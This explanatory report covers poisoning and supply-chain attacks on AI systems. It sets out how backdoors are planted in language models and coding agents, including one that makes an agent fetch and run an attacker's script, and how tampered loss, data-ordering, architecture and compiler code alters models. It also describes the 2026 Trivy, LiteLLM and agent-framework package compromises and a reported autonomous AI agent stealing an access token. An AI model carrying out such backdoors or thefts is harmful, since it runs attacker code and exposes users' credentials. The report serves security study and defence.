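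In one experiment, poisoning hardly changed a model's ordinary performance. Researchers gave a Pythia checkpoint five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch training run, and its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

The backdoors weakened slowly with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. So their result shows how little text it takes to plant a simple behaviour in a raw model, but not whether users of a finished product would ever encounter it.

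### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent, a system in which the model takes actions as well as writing text. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to work on a computer's command line, with the same kinds of post-training as Olmo 3: worked answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

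The planted behaviour was much more dangerous than producing gibberish. The agent was meant to respond to the trigger by issuing a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could later change the script without modifying the model again.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after deployment, unlike the backdoor attackers that NIST's taxonomy describes.

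With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached the much-quoted success rate of about 92%. But Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the malicious command appeared even once. They also published the rates for a single run:

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 runs | Success in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
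| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

So a user who makes one such request to the largest model faces roughly an even chance of an attack with the file-path trigger, and less than a 2% chance with the rare string. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-run measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker is willing to break into any machine, but the right-hand column is more relevant for an attacker who has a single chance at one target.

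The two columns also show that some requests are much more vulnerable than others. If every rare-string request had the same 1.8% chance on each run, about 44% of them would succeed at least once in 32 runs. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of requests, where repeated attempts work fairly often.

The type of request may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The file-path tests used requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. They checked the poisoned models on ordinary shell commands and on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, and the malicious command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs after post-training. They don't report a matching check with set-up requests and a neutral file path, so there is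 some doubt about how much of the 92.7% comes from the company's name and how much from the type of request.

The form of the poison made a large difference. Some of the poisoned text imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and some took the form of ordinary technical documents that stated the connection as a fact. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations scored 3.2% on the 32-run measure, and the documents scored 92.7%. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that post-training teaches the model new ways to reply, which easily overwrites an imitated reply but does not correct a false belief. A filter that screens only for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

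If anything, post-training made the attack more visible. Before post-training, when the largest model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, the attack's success rate averaged 30.2% and varied enormously between repetitions. The rate rose to 92.0% after the model learned from worked answers, and barely changed in the two later stages. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned model averaged 58.5% and a clean model 58.3%.

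Hu and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and the results in the table support this over the range they tested. But all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The smaller models' resistance might come partly from their longer training relative to their size. In extra runs that kept the ratio near 25 and used 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, success on the 32-run measure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results make the trend less certain, but they don't refute it, because each came from a single run and results for the same set-up could differ several-fold between repetitions.

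### How much text is that?

The table below compares the figures of 250 documents and 0.1% by applying both to a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the size that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. It also includes 0.0005%, the lowest rate at which Hu and colleagues' attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still occasionally worked. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' study and 200 in Hu and colleagues' study.

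| Amount of poison | Share of 260 billion tokens | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00016% | 420,000 | 250 |
| 0.0005% (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0005% | 1.3 million | 6,500 |
| 0.1% (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% | 260 million | 1.3 million |

At about three-quarters of a word per token, 420,000 tokens is as long as three or four novels, which one person could publish. An attacker who needs 260 million tokens has to publish the equivalent of about 2,000 novels and get all of it past the filters.

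The corpus Hu and colleagues actually used for their 0.0005% result was smaller, at 100 billion tokens, so the poison came to 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. But in Hu and colleagues' test with the rare string, the malicious command appeared at least once in 32 runs for only 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual runs. Similar amounts of poison thus had very different effects on a raw model that had to produce nonsense and a finished agent that had to issue a specific command. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five single runs, none of which succeeded after post-training. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, and 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens.

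Hu and colleagues' results also don't settle whether the more dangerous backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus, because when they lowered the share in the 100-billion-token corpus, the number fell too. To poison a 260-billion-token corpus, an attacker would still need 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of the total, if the number matters, but 260 million if the share matters.

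The difference between needing a fixed share of the corpus and needing a fixed number of poisoned tokens grows with the size of the corpus. For Olmo 3's mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. If the number matters rather than the share, 100 million tokens would be enough, which is under 0.002% of the mixture but still half a million documents.

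### Poisoning the later stages

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so a few poisoned examples make up a larger share of them. Even so, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. To teach it this distinction, they included one example of the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example in which it complied. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

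Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger, with no special text, and needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. Language models need information about each token's position, since otherwise they could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That information also indicates roughly how long the input is. Wen and colleagues paired long inputs with malicious answers, so the model learned to give such answers once an input passed a certain length. They assume an attacker who supplies some of the fine-tuning data, knows its format and can estimate how the model will count tokens, but does not control the training.

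One version of the backdoor made models reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot. Another activated when a conversation grew long and tried to send its contents to the attacker. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that the model produced the fake email command in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens. Wen and colleagues call this second attack a proof of concept, because it also depends on the application letting the model send email without human approval. The same article reports that about 40% of attacks still worked after substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task.

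Coding agents are a more valuable target, since people routinely let them run commands. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn that poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both let an attacker run code. Hu and colleagues had set post-training data aside, assuming it is usually private and safe, but Olmo 3's team built theirs partly on open datasets from other groups. Developers also increasingly train a cheaper model on records of a strong model acting on live websites, which gives the owners of those websites some influence over the data.

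*Kerkoporta* (2026) studies this kind of attack on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, trained on the recorded work of a much larger model in the same family. It runs the tests in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, which people already use to run coding agents. These are closer to real use than the single commands in Hu and colleagues' experiments, though the models are still small.

### What remains untested

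The largest model in either pretraining study had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that was later made into an agent had 4 billion. Leading models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but did not have the budget to test this.

The experimental models differ from modern ones in more than size. Souly and colleagues gave their larger models about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Olmo 3's mixture contains about 185 for each parameter of its 32-billion-parameter version. Modern developers also add a midtraining stage, which might weaken a backdoor or, if poison gets into the midtraining text, strengthen it. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say its effect is unknown. Leading developers' post-training is also much more extensive than that of Hu and colleagues, who spent a few hours on each stage.

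Both studies put the poison directly into the training data, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to a web corpus that its makers had already filtered, so neither measured how much a developer's filters would have removed. Filters might easily catch Souly and colleagues' random tokens, but documents that read like normal technical writing would be harder to catch. In *Pretraining data can be poisoned through computational propaganda* (2026), Graf and colleagues found that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines, according to Hu and colleagues. That makes the attack more plausible, but an attacker would still need to place enough poisoned content on the web.

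Finally, these experiments used simple behaviours that are easy to describe and score, namely gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding agent insert a subtle security flaw suited to whatever program it was working on. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a flexible backdoor, and how much poisoned data that would take.

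### Has anyone done it for real?

The attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay and on VirusTotal harmed deployed systems through their training data. Those systems learned from what users submitted, so the attackers could supply training data directly and quickly see whether they had succeeded.

Much less is documented about the poisoning of models trained on web-scale datasets. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned such a dataset. They had also searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which a company that speculates in domain names was using to show advertisements. But they were looking for only one method of attack, and their downloads of LAION-400M date from 2021 and 2022.

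In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated a way to plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company had not seen attackers use it. Because the technique involves no poisoned data, this is little evidence about whether attackers use poisoning.

Researchers planted the gibberish and remote-command backdoors described above in their own models, so these backdoors are not evidence that anyone has harmed a production language model this way. The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, though. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat Carlini and colleagues' search on it, and a backdoored model can behave normally for years if nobody supplies the trigger.

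## How do compromised software packages reach training systems?

Once someone installs a compromised software package, the malicious code in it can run on that person's computer. Poisoned data, by contrast, has to get past a developer's filters and then affect the model despite all the clean data around it.

Most Python developers get their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. When a developer requests a package, an installer downloads it along with the other packages it depends on. Code in any of these packages runs with the permissions of the person or automated service using it, so it can usually read the same files and passwords.

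Malicious code can run during installation, because some packages include a script that prepares them for the user's machine. It can also run later, when a program imports (loads) the package. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for calling Mistral AI's models. The developers of LiteLLM, the library for connecting applications to language models, reported that this malicious code ran on import.

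Python also runs certain files every time it starts. If a package adds one, the code in it runs whenever anyone uses Python in that environment, even for an unrelated program. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 used both methods. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported one part of the library, and version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran without an import.

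### How much does the number of packages matter?

Gao and colleagues counted 305 dependencies for Transformers and 14 for Requests, even though the Requests count included packages needed only for its development. None of the packages they checked from 50 popular Linux projects had more than 150 dependencies.

If each of n packages has the same yearly chance p of being compromised, and the packages are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is:

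1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows the value of p. If it is 0.01%, the result is 0.14% for 14 packages and 3.0% for 305. When p is this small, the result is close to n times p, so a project with about 22 times as many dependencies has nearly 22 times the risk.

Packages aren't independent, though, because they often share maintainers, build services and tools, so one theft can compromise several. For a given p, this lowers the chance of any compromise in a year but raises the average number of packages affected when one happens. In the extreme case where all 305 packages could only be compromised together, the yearly chance would be 0.01%.

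The value of p also varies between packages, since one with millions of users is a more attractive target. A compromise harms only people who get the bad version, which may be available for just a few hours. The count of 305 probably includes optional packages that an ordinary installation of Transformers leaves out, so 3.0% would be too high for many users even if p were right.

A dependency count leaves out the tools that a package's developers use to test and publish it. The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with one of these tools.

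### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their build and release systems, which often hold the credentials for publishing new versions.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, gives a detailed timeline in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub and stole an access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua refers only to "attackers", but the security company ARMO (2026) attributes this first theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw.

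Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials over a few days, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

On March 19 the attacker used the remaining access to change the Trivy "action", a component that projects on GitHub use to run the scanner. Projects usually choose a version of the action by its tag, a label that maintainers can move from one piece of code to another. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so projects that had not changed anything began running it. The code stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

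The attacker also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, which was available for over three hours, while the altered tags remained a danger for about twelve hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* notes that the attacker had not exploited a bug in Trivy's code, so a scanner that looks for known bugs would have had no basis for flagging the malicious version.

LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies three mistakes that let the attackers get from Trivy to LiteLLM. The build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which Trivy could read but didn't need.

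The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they never changed the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

The backdoor in LiteLLM might have gone unnoticed for longer if the attackers had not made a mistake. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found that his computer had run out of memory shortly after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and launched another, and so on.

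### How long were the bad versions available?

LiteLLM says the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes. According to PyPI, the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and most of the remaining time passed before PyPI blocked the package.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is more likely to be right than 40 minutes. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, and it estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, all versions together would get only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes. They would get about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. This fits PyPI's own conclusion that 40–50% of installations fetched the newest version. The number of people affected was probably much lower than 119,000, because automated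 systems often download the same package repeatedly.

The other half or so had pinned LiteLLM, so their installers kept fetching the older version they had chosen, which the attackers had not changed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, was unaffected for the same reason. But some people who had never chosen to install LiteLLM were exposed because another package they installed depended on it without pinning it.

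Pinning Trivy's action to a tag did not protect users, because the attacker had moved the tags. According to a copy of Trivy's security advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), users were safe if they had pinned it to a safe commit, which identifies the exact code by a fingerprint.

The security company Akamai (2026) describes an attack on Telnyx, a package for communications services, a few days after the similar attack on LiteLLM. PyPI traces both compromises to credentials exposed through Trivy, and reports that it quarantined the malicious Telnyx release 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones with misleading names, but these attackers altered packages that people already used. Each theft could yield credentials for publishing other packages, which the attackers could then compromise in the same way.

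In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The count suggests how many companies might have needed to replace their credentials, though it doesn't show that the attackers broke into all of them.

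### The breach at Mercor

One victim, Mercor, was part of the supply chain for training data. It hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce material that improves AI models. When the company first confirmed the breach, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Mercor has since confirmed that the breach resulted from the attack on LiteLLM. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated June 25, tells affected workers that the malware gave an attacker access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30. The letter mistakenly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy, but in a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) correctly describes compromised versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. Neither document explains how the attacker used those credentials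 to reach Mercor's data. The dates in the letter show that the attacker still had access days after PyPI had removed the compromised versions.

It is less clear what the attacker took. Mercor says the attack affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, had a "very limited" impact on customer information, and involved no employee data. Lapsus$, a criminal group known for extortion, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that samples the group published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

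By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. They allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims.

AI developers also worried that the attacker might have taken the datasets they had ordered or learned about their secret projects. Nolan mentions reports of this but calls them unconfirmed. Mercor says many customers work on their own platforms, which limited what the attacker could reach.

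Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and other major labs were reconsidering theirs, according to a WIRED report summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor was not counting Meta.

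None of these accounts describes anyone altering training data. Someone who could edit a training-data company's files would be well placed to poison a customer's model, but the evidence from Mercor shows only that the attacker read and copied data.

### A second attack on LiteLLM

After the March compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system to separate the build steps and rely less on long-lived passwords. Attackers compromised it again in October 2026. LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched software flaw, but *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a key that someone had accidentally published in May.

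The leaked key controlled an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake quickly and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker used it on October 10 to enter the platform and steal a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker access to all of the organisation's code. The attacker used that access to steal tokens from two engineers as well.

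LiteLLM releases normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a copy of the project whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

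In March the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release system. This time the system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, according to LiteLLM, so a valid signature did not guarantee that the code was safe.

PyPI offered the compromised version of LiteLLM for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The article also reports that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals can use such credentials to run expensive models at the victim's expense.

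### Microsoft's agent framework

On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. As with LiteLLM, a startup file ran the malicious code whenever Python started. The framework otherwise worked normally.

The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had blocked the first, so blocking a version did not revoke the attacker's permission to publish. The three security companies that analysed the attack do not explain how the attacker got that permission.

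The malicious code copied stored credentials and tried to get new access tokens from cloud services. Replacing the copied credentials would not have been enough, because any new tokens might remain valid. The code also looked for credentials for Hugging Face, where many developers publish models and datasets. Depending on its permissions, a stolen Hugging Face token could let an attacker replace a model that other people download.

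### Did any of these attacks reach training systems?

Two earlier incidents involved software that people use directly for training. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a dependency that PyTorch distributed from its own site, and people who installed preview versions of PyTorch got the malicious package instead. Gao and colleagues say it could send sensitive data from users' machines to an attacker.

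In December 2024, attackers hijacked the build system of Ultralytics, a library for training and running image-recognition models, and released versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. PyPI later analysed the attack.

| Compromised software | Date | Main use | How the attacker could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch dependency | December 2022 | Training and running models | Registered the dependency's name on PyPI |
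| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Training and running image models | Hijacked the build system |
| Trivy | March 2026 | Checking software for flaws | Credentials left valid after an earlier theft |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | Calling deployed models | PyPI credentials stolen through Trivy |
| LiteLLM | October 2026 | Calling deployed models | GitHub tokens stolen with a leaked key |
| agent-framework | November 2026 | Building agents on deployed models | Unknown |

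The PyTorch and Ultralytics incidents very likely reached some training machines, because people use this software to train models. LiteLLM and agent-framework mostly serve applications built on finished models. A training team might still use LiteLLM, for instance to generate synthetic data with another company's model, and any startup file it installed would run in the same Python environment as the team's own code. But none of the incident reports identifies an affected training run.

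There is also no report that any of the six attacks altered a model. The attackers seem to have wanted things they could use or sell quickly, such as cloud credentials, cryptocurrency and data for extortion. Changing a model without its developers noticing would have taken longer, required more knowledge of machine learning and brought a less certain reward.

The investigations were also poorly suited to finding an altered model. LiteLLM compared its published packages with their source code and searched them for known malicious files. This was the right way to identify safe releases, but a customer whose stolen credentials gave access to a dataset or checkpoint would have had to check those files separately.

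## Can tampered training software alter a model without touching its data?

The attackers who compromised Trivy and LiteLLM wanted to steal credentials and data. Malicious code on a training machine could also change the model, even if every example in the dataset is genuine.

Training repeats one small step many thousands of times:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · ∇L(F, θₖ, Bₖ)

Here θₖ is the model's parameters after k steps, Bₖ is the next batch of examples, and η is the learning rate. F is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an answer. The gradient ∇L shows how changing each parameter would change the loss.

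Data poisoning changes what is in Bₖ, but software controls the rest of the formula. One piece of code calculates the loss, another picks the examples for each batch, usually with random numbers, and another defines the architecture. A runtime then carries out the calculations on a chip, sometimes after a compiler has translated the model into instructions for that chip. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through each of these components.

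Some of the attacks change the parameters, while others leave the parameters alone and interfere only when someone uses the model. Both kinds may arrive through the same packages. A developer could tell them apart by loading the finished parameters into clean software with a standard architecture. If the harmful behaviour remains, it is in the parameters, and reinstalling the software won't remove it. If it disappears, the parameters were fine and the model doesn't need retraining.

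### How one Python package can change another

Most machine-learning software runs in Python, where all the packages a program imports share the same memory. Gao and colleagues showed that a minor dependency can use this to replace functions and values in a much more important package. In their simplest example, a dependency changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3. PyTorch's files stay the same, but any later calculation in that program that uses PyTorch's pi uses the wrong value. A dependency can also alter variables in the function that called it, including variables that were never passed to it.

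The more serious demonstrations work the same way. In one, a dependency replaces an image classifier's main function with a version that gives a chosen answer whenever a few pixels have particular values. In another, a dependency changes a language model's tokenizer so that it adds instructions to the user's prompt after any safety filter has checked the prompt.

A third demonstration interferes with how a program shrinks images by replacing the program's chosen safe method with an unsafe one. The unsafe method uses only a few of the original pixels, so an attacker can hide a second picture that appears only when the image is shrunk.

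Gao and colleagues also describe stealing a model by hiding its parameters in the images it generates. A 256-by-256-pixel image can carry 24 kilobytes this way. At two bytes per parameter, stealing a model with a billion parameters would take about 81,000 images.

Malware scanners often look for sensitive requests to the operating system or unexpected network traffic. These attacks need neither, because they only change values in memory that the program already uses.

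The demonstrated attacks all take effect when the model runs, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how often they succeed. But Python packages also share memory during training, so a dependency could presumably replace the code that calculates the loss.

### Changing what the model learns

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed what an attacker could do with that code. Each time the training program calculates the loss, the malicious version also makes copies of some inputs, adds a trigger to them and gives them the attacker's labels. It then combines the losses on the normal and altered inputs:

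L = α₀ · L(normal) + α₁ · L(backdoor)

The model therefore trains on poisoned examples that never appear in the dataset. The attacker does not see the data, the training run or the finished model, which makes it hard to choose α₀ and α₁ in advance. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model's normal accuracy will suffer. The malicious code solves this during training by choosing the weights that make the combined gradient as small as possible:

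minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative

g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two losses. The solution gives more weight to the task with the smaller gradient so that the other task can't dominate.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored model labelled 99% of images containing the trigger as "hen". They also backdoored a face-counting model so that, when one pixel was switched off, it identified four particular people with 62% accuracy.

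In a further experiment, a model that judges film reviews learned to rate reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive 98% of the time, while its normal accuracy stayed at about 91%. The attacker would not need to do anything after training, because other people would write those reviews.

The order of the examples can also affect a model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain why by approximating the effect of N training steps:

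θ_N₊₁ ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it combines each batch with the ones before it. Developers normally shuffle their data so that the order doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but an attacker can replace the shuffle with a harmful order.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, reordering whole batches reduced test accuracy from about 91% to 78–80%. Sorting the individual examples, which also changes the makeup of each batch, reduced it to little better than guessing. Reordering batches for just one epoch (a full pass through the data) left accuracy three percentage points lower 90 epochs later. A developer might easily mistake such damage for an ordinary failed run.

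An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has to choose the examples as well as their order. Shumailov and colleagues searched for batches of genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. In their best result, the model gave the attacker's label to 91% of images with the trigger, compared with over 99% when they altered the data directly. The rate was 68% when the attacker couldn't see the model.

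Those two figures come from different batch sizes, so comparing them doesn't show how much access to the model helps. With batches of 32 images, access raised the success rate from 56% to 91%, and with batches of 64, from 49% to 77%. With batches of 128, it made almost no difference (68% without access and 69% with it). The results also depended heavily on the trigger. A second trigger, which covered as much of the image as the first, never succeeded more than 34% of the time, when chance was about 10%.

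The attacks that sort examples may be harder to carry out on large language models. The malicious code in these experiments monitored one full epoch before it interfered, but developers often train a language model on most of its text only once.

Malicious code in a runtime can combine several of these methods. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because no single runtime can support every chip. For speed, these extensions often work directly on the model's data in memory. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime that can change gradients just before the training program updates the parameters.

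Their backdoor attack does touch the data, but only slightly. An accomplice gets one image with a trigger, a false label and a faint hidden mark into the dataset. When the extension detects the mark, it repeats the image in 200 later batches and multiplies the gradients of those batches by five. The backdoor then worked on 97.2% of test images for CIFAR-10, 94.7% for CIFAR-100 and 92.9% for ImageNet. Without the extension, the same image produced a success rate of 0.3% or less.

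The paper's explanation of these results treats one image as 0.02% of the dataset, which a thousandfold boost would raise to 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002%, and the boost would raise it to only 2%. The measured success rates could still be right, but the paper's estimate of how much amplification the attack needs looks unreliable.

The extension can also steal a developer's training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Rahaman and colleagues encoded these settings in 14 bits and spread each bit over 1,024 of the model's parameters. Someone who knows the secret code can recover the settings from the released model. This worked without error in all 57 test runs, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The attack would matter to a company that publishes its models but keeps its training methods secret.

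### Changing how the model runs

Retraining a model from scratch removes a backdoor from its parameters, but not from its architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a path that carries the original image directly to a late stage of the model. A fixed calculation on this path detects a small checkerboard pattern. Its output is normally almost zero, but when the pattern is present, it is large enough to swamp the model's other calculations. The path has no trainable parameters, because training might otherwise teach the model to cancel the effect.

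The checkerboard reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 80% to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories. The researchers then discarded the parameters and trained the same architecture to recognise twelve celebrities. A BadNets-style backdoor disappeared, but the architectural one survived, and the new model labelled every face bearing the checkerboard as Will Smith.

The attacker could not have chosen that name, because it depended on the new parameters. This backdoor can only make a model fail, although Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a less symmetrical architecture might allow more control. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a later attack that still succeeded 96.2% of the time after researchers reset the parameters and retrained on ImageNet, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

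A compiler can add a backdoor even later, after the developer has finished training and testing the model, as Clifford and colleagues demonstrated in *ImpNet* (2022). Their backdoors responded to the trigger every time in both image and language models, without reducing normal accuracy. In one compiled language model, the attack added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part of the program. *ImpNet* concludes that finding such a backdoor in a compiled model is generally infeasible unless the investigator already knows exactly how the attack works. The original model is still clean, so recompiling it with a trustworthy compiler would produce a version without the backdoor.

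Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Rahaman and colleagues, found that small numerical differences introduced during compilation can also turn a model that seemed harmless into one with a backdoor.

Random numbers matter after training too, because an image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies this noise. The model produces the same picture whenever the noise, prompt and settings are the same, so an attacker who can guess a user's prompt can decide in advance which picture the user will get. The result matched the chosen picture exactly in all 100 trials for each of three versions of Stable Diffusion.

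Fixing the random numbers for a given prompt should produce the same picture each time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker can choose only among pictures the model could already produce. When the attacker did not know the prompt, similarity to the chosen picture was only 0.22–0.28 (1 means identical), compared with 0.07–0.11 for fresh noise. The prompt therefore still has a large influence, despite the paper's claim that the attack makes it irrelevant.

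You et al. also call the attack "inherently undetectable", but in their demonstration, three runs with one prompt produced three identical pictures, which a user would probably notice. They propose getting the noise from a quantum hardware device. This worked because they passed the new noise directly to the image generator, bypassing the compromised function. A malicious package that can replace one function could probably replace others, so better random numbers would not help much if the attacker still controls the software.

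### Which inspections would find the tampering?

The table covers the main version of each attack. "Weights" means the trained parameters alone, without the code that defines the architecture.

| Tampered component | What the attacker must control | When it takes effect | Would inspecting the data reveal it? | Would inspecting the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation | The code that calculates the loss | Training | No | Possibly |
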